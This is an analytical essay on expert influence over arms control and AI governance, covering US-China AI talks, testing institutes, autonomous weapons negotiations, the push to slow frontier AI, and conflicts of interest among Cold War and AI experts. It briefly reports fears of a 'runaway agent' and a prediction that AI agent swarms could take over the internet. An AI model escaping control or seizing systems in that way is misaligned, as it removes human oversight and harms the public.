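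Another explanation is that both leaders wanted something to announce. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the September summit as short on breakthroughs, and a dialogue is easy to agree on. Bessent, who led the American side, was also negotiating tariffs. Finally, former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which a government could want without accepting anything the safety experts believe.

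Much of the technical work still has to be done. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the commentary in Huxiu, a harder problem is deciding who determines that an incident is serious enough to report. If each country sets its own threshold, one may report a runaway agent that the other would treat as a software fault. Experts met at Brookings in October to discuss how to run the dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). They may well have more influence on this technical work than they had on the decision to talk.

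The talks avoid chip export controls, the subject that matters most to the race between the two countries. The American trade representative said the controls were not on the September agenda. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

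### National institutes for testing AI

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes test advanced models and research their risks. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to work towards a network of such bodies. The network, which China has never joined, first met in San Francisco that November. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, on a model from Meta.

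The link with experts is clearest in Britain. The institute grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written in the Financial Times that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. Bengio advised the taskforce, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his alignment work, became head of AI safety at the American institute. As Haas's theory predicts, members of the AI safety community took government posts within months.

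Political leaders had their own reasons for creating the institutes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on AI and needed a response to ChatGPT's sudden success, and most companies preferred voluntary testing to regulation. But governments could have responded in many other ways, such as creating a licensing office or a fund for start-ups. They probably would not have chosen laboratories that look for dangerous capabilities if researchers had not already been worried about those capabilities.

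The American institute has outlasted the administration that created it, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. Britain had already changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and in December 2025 the network also dropped "safety", becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The staff still test models, and the American centre and its Chinese counterpart would be obvious places to carry out the exchange Bessent described. But an institute that a government values for helping its own companies will be less willing to share what it learns with a rival country.

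### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 people, including the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, to advise him on AI. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact that September, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

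This looks like the most direct case of governments adopting an expert proposal, but the final report appeared only three days before governments adopted the compact. Diplomats had been negotiating drafts that mentioned a panel since the spring, so only the advisers' earlier work could have influenced those drafts. Canada and France had also proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, in 2018, before the advisory body existed. Guterres chose the advisers and already wanted a role for the UN, so they may partly have given expert backing to something he would have pursued anyway.

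The great powers did not support the UN panel equally. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN. American officials may still read the evidence the panel publishes, but their government has not committed to taking it seriously.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and Chinese officials have presented the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and skills with developing countries.

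Western and Chinese experts had been asking for international AI bodies since at least 2023, but for different purposes. That year, OpenAI's leaders wrote about an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems and require audits. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice wanted an international authority that could coordinate national regulators. China's plan is much closer to the Chinese government's existing goals of more influence over global rules and closer ties with developing countries. Chinese experts probably helped with the language on safety and risk, but there is little sign that they were responsible for the plan.

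### Autonomous weapons

Member governments of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, put autonomous weapons on their agenda in November 2013 and began talks in 2014. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 members agreed in Geneva to start developing an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

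Technical experts were the first to warn about autonomous weapons. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and two philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called on governments to discuss limits. In 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, later a founder of IDAIS, helped make a short film about tiny drones that hunt people, which delegates in Geneva watched in 2017.

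Campaigners took that concern to governments. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and five months later a coalition of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the end of 2013, governments had agreed to hold talks. The British charity Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats have argued about ever since. The researchers' letter came two years after the subject reached the UN agenda, so at most it helped keep the subject there.

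States decided what happened next. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons two days after the Human Rights Watch report, too soon to have been a response. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which gives commanders more freedom than the campaigners' phrase. Most governments went into this year's Geneva talks favouring a binding agreement, but those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries for the outcome. The Guardian's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), puts more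 weight on Russian objections.

The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody objected would be only 28 per cent. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 governments supported a new law, but because any member could block a decision, campaigners gained little by winning over one more government that had no such weapons.

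They could try elsewhere, as campaigners and friendly governments did when they left the same forum to negotiate bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those efforts produced binding treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Some supporters argue that the treaties made the weapons less respectable even among non-members. A treaty on autonomous weapons may be less likely to have that effect, because armies have found more and more uses for drones in Ukraine, including drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators.

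Ziegler (2026), a professor of international law, calls the result a "minimal consensus" in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The campaigners deserve most of the credit for the negotiation existing, and technical experts deserve credit for some of the arguments. Neither group has yet persuaded a leading military power to give up a weapon it wants. The main test will be the text negotiators produce by 2028.

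### The push to slow frontier AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The letter was unusual because any resulting limits would apply to the signatories' own work.

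On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless developers slowed down, and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

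Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period is the most original of these ideas, because it would limit the speed of AI development without requiring agreement on which capabilities are too dangerous.

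President Trump's responses have varied. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a day later he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month he agreed to the incident channel with China, but was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might end the United States' lead. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation"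 (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The task force is the only new body here. It came three weeks after Amodei's essay, and industry leaders have easy access to the White House, so the essay may have influenced its creation. But American officials were already preparing for AI talks with China, and midterm elections in which AI was an issue were a month away. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force also suggests more interest in foreign threats than in the pace of American companies. David Sacks, who advises Trump, rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the leading companies. Experts and executives seem to have made it harder for the president to dismiss the subject, but they have not won any of the limits they asked for.

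Beijing's public response was hostile. In the September essay, Amodei asked Washington both to cooperate with China on a slowdown and to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry also attacked the essay, and the title of Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) sums up the reaction. Yet Castillo and Chan also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese officials objected to the American lead Amodei wanted to preserve but did not deny that AI is dangerous.

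The history of the ABM Treaty makes this reaction unsurprising, since the Soviet Union was not ready to freeze its forces until it had roughly caught up. Whether China has caught up in AI depends on the measure. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 in head-to-head comparisons and the best Chinese model 1,464, which means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A Chinese official might accept a freeze on fair terms if he judged by the models, but if he judged by the chips he would suspect that a slowdown combined with export controls was meant to make the American lead permanent.

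### How much influence?

The grades below cover the whole effort since about 2012. They apply to what governments did, because many experts would have been content with much less.

| Kind of influence | Grade | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda: what governments discuss | Strong | Experts and campaigners raised autonomous weapons before any UN talks | Accidents, elections and summits often decided the timing |
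| Wording: how governments describe the problem | Moderate | The 2021 commission's proposal on nuclear weapons reappeared in Lima | Leaders accepted the words that cost them least, and "super intelligence" came from Trump |
| Institutions: bodies that last | Moderate | Safety researchers helped to build and run the testing institutes | Governments have changed the institutes' purpose, and the United States opposed the UN panel |
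| Binding limits on what the great powers build | None so far | No agreement obliges the United States or China to forgo an AI system or weapon | Negotiations on autonomous weapons have only just begun |

AI expert networks have not produced binding limits, but neither had the nuclear arms controllers by 1963, when they had a hotline, an American agency and a treaty that still allowed underground testing. The ABM Treaty came twelve years after the *Daedalus* issue. Twelve years from the first IDAIS meeting in 2023 would be 2035, and few AI experts think they have that long.

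## Whose interests do arms control experts serve?

Many of the people who want governments to slow AI down work for the companies that are building it. Similarly, some leading opponents of missile defence in the 1960s also advised the Pentagon and companies that made missiles. Politicians and the public trusted these experts partly because they seemed independent. If they weren't, their advice may have suffered from capture, which is when experts' advice shifts towards the interests of those who fund them, employ them or give them access.

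### Wilson's charge

Wilson (2025) makes the sharpest version of this charge in *Strange Stability*, a history of the scientists and strategists who created arms control. Wilson calls them "R&D elites", who moved between universities, weapons contractors and government committees, and whose institutions depended on research money. He argues that they claimed to restrain the military-industrial complex while serving it, sometimes without realising it. Publishers Weekly (2025) welcomed the book as a "sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology".

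Wilson thinks the experts used the idea of stability to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he points out that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of strategic stability. The word also meant different things to different people. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, a summary of an early talk by Wilson, reports that the strategists meant a fixed balance of deterrence, while Wiesner, who had trained as a control engineer, wanted a system of continual feedback to correct the arms race. In 1969, both supporters and opponents of the Safeguard system appealed to stability.

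This flexibility is a weakness, but it doesn't make the theory a mere excuse for what the armed forces and their contractors already wanted. An explanation that comes after the fact can still be right, and engineers often build things before anyone explains why they work. The theory also implied that a nationwide missile defence would be a mistake, even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff were asking for one.

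Wilson also objects to how the arms controllers treated disarmament. They argued that nobody could verify it, and that the first country to rearm would have a large advantage. He calls this argument convenient for the research organisations they represented, which it was, but it may also have been right. If two countries each have 1,000 missiles, one that hides another 20 gains almost nothing, whereas the same 20 could decide a war if both countries were supposed to have none. It is more serious that hardly anyone was paid to look for solutions to these problems.

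Wilson's case is hardest to dismiss where it concerns research. The arms controllers might oppose building a weapon, but they nearly always favoured studying it further, a position he calls "development without deployment". Some of them gained scientifically as well as financially. Wilson's doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), describes consultants who studied whether lasers could shoot down missiles and founded a new field of physics, nonlinear optics, while doing the calculations.

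### Bethe and Garwin

Wilson's best-known example is an article that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, and Garwin had designed the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb. They explained how an attacker could defeat a missile defence with decoys, or by setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind its radars. The article made them famous as insiders who had publicly dissented.

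According to Wilson, both men had helped the government develop missile defences, and their draft was much friendlier to the system than the version the magazine printed. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, an essay that applies the book to AI, describes the episode as one in which editors turned two supporters of the weapon into accidental whistleblowers. Wilson admits that it is hard to say why the men accepted the changes, but he infers that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders.

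He repeated the charge in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026. The magazine's index page, *Hans Bethe*, lists four replies. Two of the respondents had personal reasons to object, since von Hippel had worked with both physicists and Tom Garwin is Richard Garwin's son. The historian Bernstein (2026) went back to several of the documents for the most detailed reply, *Responsibility in scholarship*.

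Bernstein's best evidence is a letter attacking Safeguard that Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969. Garwin wrote in it, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard", which he would not have told them if he were hiding his work on missile defence. Bernstein also found that Wilson had made some documents sound firmer than they are. In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be" valid arguments connected with an early missile defence called Nike-Zeus, and Wilson dropped the "may be". A 1965 panel recommended more design work and research, as Wilson reports, but it also warned that deployment might leave the United States worse off in the long run.

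Bernstein is less convincing about the draft. He notes that the printed article referred to reducing a defence's effectiveness, while the magazine advertised it as nullifying the effectiveness of every system so far conceived. A 1980 biography of Bethe had already noted that the article allowed for a defence of missile silos. This suggests the editors exaggerated the physicists' opposition, which is close to Wilson's claim, though it makes the change of mind smaller. The question may stay open, because the US government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online.

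The experts' financial interests are also complicated. Garwin worked for IBM, and in an interview, *Richard Garwin* (Aaserud 1986), he said that he gave his government consulting fees to the company so that they could not influence him. He later kept his fees from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, because he did that work during his holidays. The interview's summary lists consultancies with two weapons contractors, Avco and Convair, but gives no dates, and Bernstein doubts that Garwin worked for any outside contractor after about 1952. IBM itself had sold the government computers for air defence. Bethe was a paid consultant to Avco, which made re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they descend. Avco therefore stood to gain from offensive missiles, and it isn't obvious that it would have wanted Bethe to support missile defence.

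### What a conflict of interest can show

A conflict of interest can lead an expert to mislead others or make a mistake, but it does not show that the expert did either. Whether decoys could fool the Sentinel missile defense system, as Hans Bethe argued, did not depend on who was paying him.

Whose interests an expert serves does affect how far a listener who can't check the physics should trust the advice. Suppose a senator thinks a piece of advice has an even chance of being sound, and advisers behave as in this table of invented numbers.

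| Advice | Chance of giving it if it is sound | Chance of giving it if it is unsound | Senator's belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fund more research" | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 51 per cent |
| "Do not deploy the system" | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |

Scientists who live on research grants will recommend research almost regardless of the facts, so a senator can learn almost nothing from that recommendation. A senator can learn much more from their opposition to deployment, if it goes against the scientists' interests.

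Wilson would question that last condition. If contractors' laboratories could sustain themselves indefinitely on research, their consultants risked little by opposing deployment. The ABM Treaty fits his view fairly well, since it let research continue. But some of the opposition took place out of public view. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, recalls that science advisers had successfully opposed two earlier systems from within the government. Going public also had drawbacks. An obituary in Peace Magazine, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, describes Garwin's conflict with the Nixon administration over missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished the president's science advisory committee in 1973. In 1991 Bethe and Garwin were still writing to Congress in defence of the treaty, long after publicity could have done much for their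 careers.

Officials also exploited the experts' reputations. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* has a chapter on how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about Sentinel and Safeguard. In 1969, for example, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told senators that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky about Safeguard, but Panofsky testified that the two had met by chance at an airport.

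Wilson's history therefore affects the arms controllers' standing more than the case for the treaty. They were part of the state rather than outsiders restraining it, and they wanted its research to continue, but many of them gave it unwelcome advice on deployment. Their access also made them useful. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, colleagues recall that having his name on a report protected them from the objection that they had not seen the classified information.

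### Who pays for nuclear policy research

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for the same problem among today's nuclear policy analysts in *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022). They examined where leading foreign policy think tanks get their money and interviewed analysts and grant managers. They found that it was normal for the think tanks to take money from companies and governments with a stake in nuclear weapons. The interviews suggested that funders occasionally interfered with what analysts published and that, more often, analysts avoided subjects that might upset a donor. The interviews also pointed to what the paper calls perspective filtering, in which organisations whose views suit rich donors grow and hire while others stay small, without anyone being pressured.

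Interviews can show that these things happen but not how often, and people who have fallen out with an employer may be more willing to talk. Perspective filtering is also hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement, since a donor may support an analyst because the analyst is right. But it explains how a field could become biased even if everyone in it were honest. Wilson's critics mostly defend the integrity of two individuals and don't address this possibility.

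Funding totals for the whole field can mislead because one organisation may receive most of the money. In 2020 Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy, a Washington research group, traced more than $1 billion that the US government and defence contractors gave to 50 leading American think tanks from 2014 to 2019. Nearly all of it went to RAND for contract research. The next largest recipients each got less than $10 million over the six years, still enough to pay for several analysts a year.

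### Experts who wanted more weapons

Other experts drove the arms race openly. The physicist Edward Teller helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed a test ban and spent decades promoting missile defence. He and Bethe gave opposite advice on nuclear testing. In 1962, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* treated their quarrel as the classic example of scientific opinion that was "honestly held" but rested on political judgement.

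In the early 1980s, Edward Teller told the Reagan administration that the Livermore laboratory was developing a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at missiles. In December 1983 he wrote to the president's science adviser that the project was almost ready for engineering, although the physics was still uncertain. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Livermore, wrote a correction, but the laboratory's director refused to send it, and Woodruff later resigned his post. The laser never worked as a weapon. Reagan had his own reasons for announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, including a long-standing dislike of relying on retaliation, but Teller gave him a scientific reason to believe in missile defence, as he already wanted to. Teller's laboratory also stood to gain, and its secrecy made his claims hard to check.

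The 1976 Team B exercise was meant to improve expert advice through competition. Wohlstetter and others had complained that American intelligence underestimated the Soviet build-up, and the complaint had some merit for missile numbers in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, whose members included Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

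Much of the panel's evidence was poor. Its members suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. When they found no sign of a new kind of submarine detector, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one secretly. A Senate committee later criticised the choice of members, nearly all of whom had distrusted détente from the start. The panel's conclusions reached the press within weeks and helped opponents of arms control for years. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency had substantially overestimated the growth of Soviet strategic forces every year from 1974 to 1986.

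### AI experts and their employers

AI experts have closer ties to companies than Bethe or Garwin did. Many leading AI researchers work full-time for AI companies and own shares in them. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported that, of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Companies have also tried to control what experts say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it.

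Charitable funders can also have personal ties to the experts they fund. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei and his sister later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. The foundation's main donor was an early investor in the company, and Karnofsky later joined it.

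Matias thinks that people who warn of future catastrophe may be trying to build something like the military-industrial complex, which would give them job security. He acknowledges that independent researchers like himself also have a financial interest, because they want paid posts evaluating AI. A financial interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss an argument, since people on both sides have one.

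David Sacks, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", had said much the same about Anthropic a year earlier. Amodei replied at the time that the company had supported a California law that exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. Sacks himself had investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, according to a November 2025 count by the New York Times. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

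Whether the plan would favour the leading companies depends on its details. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion and 20% from one with $100 million, so an exemption for small companies matters a great deal. The effect of the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to judge. If the wait applied to every company's models, a developer two months behind would stay two months behind, and the charge of capture would be plausible. If it applied only to the first company to reach a new level, the charge would be weak, because followers would catch up and a market leader would be asking for a rule that hurt it.

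Chatbot subscribers raised a similar suspicion when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors when they publicly supported slowing down AI development. The companies would save money if none of them had to race the others. But competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even if the legislation would benefit them.

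A private agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, even if the companies had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. The law therefore makes company experts depend on government if they want a coordinated slowdown, which is probably good, because a safety agreement could easily turn into a cartel.

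Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic came from people who share its fears. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. A group this mixed can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor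 of Anthropic, though for a salary of one dollar and no shares.

Anthropic has argued since its early years that others will build powerful AI anyway, and that it needs to work with the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. The argument is respectable, but it is very close to the position Wilson criticises, in which the remedy for a dangerous technology is always more research by the people who profit from it. It may also be weaker for AI than it was for missile defence, because an interceptor that exists only as a research project threatens nobody, whereas an advanced model could do harm inside the laboratory, or speed up work on the next model, before any customer uses it. Amodei's support for giving the government power to block training counts in the company's favour, but it would count for more if the company had kept a promise that required it to give something up whether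 or not Congress acted.

### What might help

Disclosure is the simplest remedy for conflicts of interest, but it works less well than people expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Disclosure does help specialists, who can use it to decide what to check, but it has to be made when the advice is given. Historians are still arguing about Bethe's consulting almost sixty years later, and the papers are locked away.

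Independent funding is better but unreliable. The MacArthur Foundation gave more than $100 million for work on nuclear policy between 2014 and 2020, as Bryan Bender reported in Politico, and then decided to leave the field. Organisations that had relied on it had to look for other funders, most obviously companies and governments. Public funding lasts longer, but it exposes experts to ministers' wishes, as the AI testing institutes have found.

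Team B gave rival expert teams a bad reputation, which they only partly deserve. Its organisers chose people who already agreed with one another and kept the evidence secret, so outsiders could not judge which team had the better case. The American Physical Society did better when it studied laser and particle-beam weapons for missile defence. Its panel included scientists from both weapons laboratories and universities, saw classified data and published a report in 1987. The panel found that it would take at least another decade of research even to know whether such weapons could work. Teller's claims had gained support in settings where colleagues could not openly contradict him.

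For AI, open evidence would mean letting outsiders test the models and publish what they find. Much then depends on who chooses and pays the testers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true figure. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

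Governments could pay AI evaluators in the same way, from a levy on the companies. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because a pollution reading can be checked with an instrument in an afternoon, while two competent teams can disagree for months about what a model can do. Few people also have the skills, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would be testing.

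## How can a rival government exploit exchanges between experts?

Experts can also serve a foreign government, sometimes without knowing it. A government can send delegates who repeat its position while seeming to speak for themselves. It can also exploit scientists' trust in one another to spread a lie, and use visits and joint projects to collect knowledge for its weapons programmes.

### Delegates with instructions

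Western scientists went to the Pugwash conferences as individuals, while Soviet scientists went as a delegation approved by the Communist Party. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* reconstructs this arrangement from the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee. The Soviet delegation to the first conference, in 1957, had four members. Three were scientists, led by Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, party member and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator and aide, but he also watched the meeting for the KGB.

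The Soviet delegates to the 1958 conference in Quebec had twelve pages of directives on what to say about Sputnik, the need to stop nuclear tests, and radiation. They were to treat radiation as a danger of weapons but not of civilian reactors. In 1959 the Academy's leaders told the delegates to demolish Western objections that underground explosions were hard to detect, a problem that official seismologists were arguing about that year. A Soviet physicist who dismissed the problem may well have believed what he said, but he had orders to dismiss it either way.

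The party also wanted publicity. In August 1957, on its orders, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement that praised Pugwash and supported a test moratorium without inspections. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, finds that Soviet leaders hoped foreign guests at the 1960 Moscow conference would vouch at home for the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions.

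But the same supervision let Soviet leaders hear foreign arguments, because Topchiev had to report what the foreigners said. In October 1959 he sent the party's Central Committee a paper by the American physicist Leo Szilard, who favoured a balance of terror between the two countries. Topchiev called it a "cynical price list of cities" and advised against printing it, but the leadership had a summary of an idea it rejected in its own propaganda. Topchiev also passed on Szilard's proposal for small unofficial talks between Soviet and American scientists. The first took place in Moscow in 1960 and grew into the study group that later discussed missile defence.

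The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who attended Pugwash conferences, thought it was an advantage that the Soviet delegates were close to power. A more independent Soviet scientist would have been a better guide to what his colleagues believed, but probably couldn't have got a letter to Khrushchev. Delegates acting on government instructions do the most harm when their hosts think they are independent. Few people at Pugwash made that mistake, and some Western scientists complained in 1958 when the Soviet delegate Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev.

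### Ovchinnikov's secret programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme involved a much more serious deception. The United States gave up its offensive programme in November 1969. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty banning such weapons. He names a small group of senior Academy scientists among those who kept the programme going.

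The best known was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who became a vice-president of the Academy in 1974, before he was 41. He promoted the idea that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons, and he sat on the secret council that directed the work. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge's article *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, he used the military promise of molecular biology to win research money, including a reported $300 million in 1984 for a new home for his institute.

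The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Some plants could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy chief, lists the Academy of Sciences among the institutions that took part.

Ovchinnikov kept his standing abroad, and the American Philosophical Society elected him a member in 1977. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* recounts a 1984 Wall Street Journal allegation that he directed three laboratories working on military genetics. But many American biologists had come to distrust such accusations. The US government had accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use in South-East Asia, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others had shown that much of the supposed poison, known as yellow rain,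 was bee droppings.

In October 1986, while Ovchinnikov was abroad, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences visited his institute to discuss the control of biological weapons. The delegation's leader, Joshua Lederberg, was a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked against biological weapons for sixteen years. The American record of the talks, National Academy of Sciences (1986), describes rapid agreement that such weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. In his own memo, Lederberg (1986) noted that nearly all the Soviet scientists had little background in the subject, that officials had briefed them about a week before, and that the man from the Defence Ministry never spoke. Some of these scientists may have known nothing about the Soviet weapons programme, which would have made them more convincing.

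### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory in the city. The cause mattered because a release of spores from a military site would suggest weapons work rather than a public health failure.

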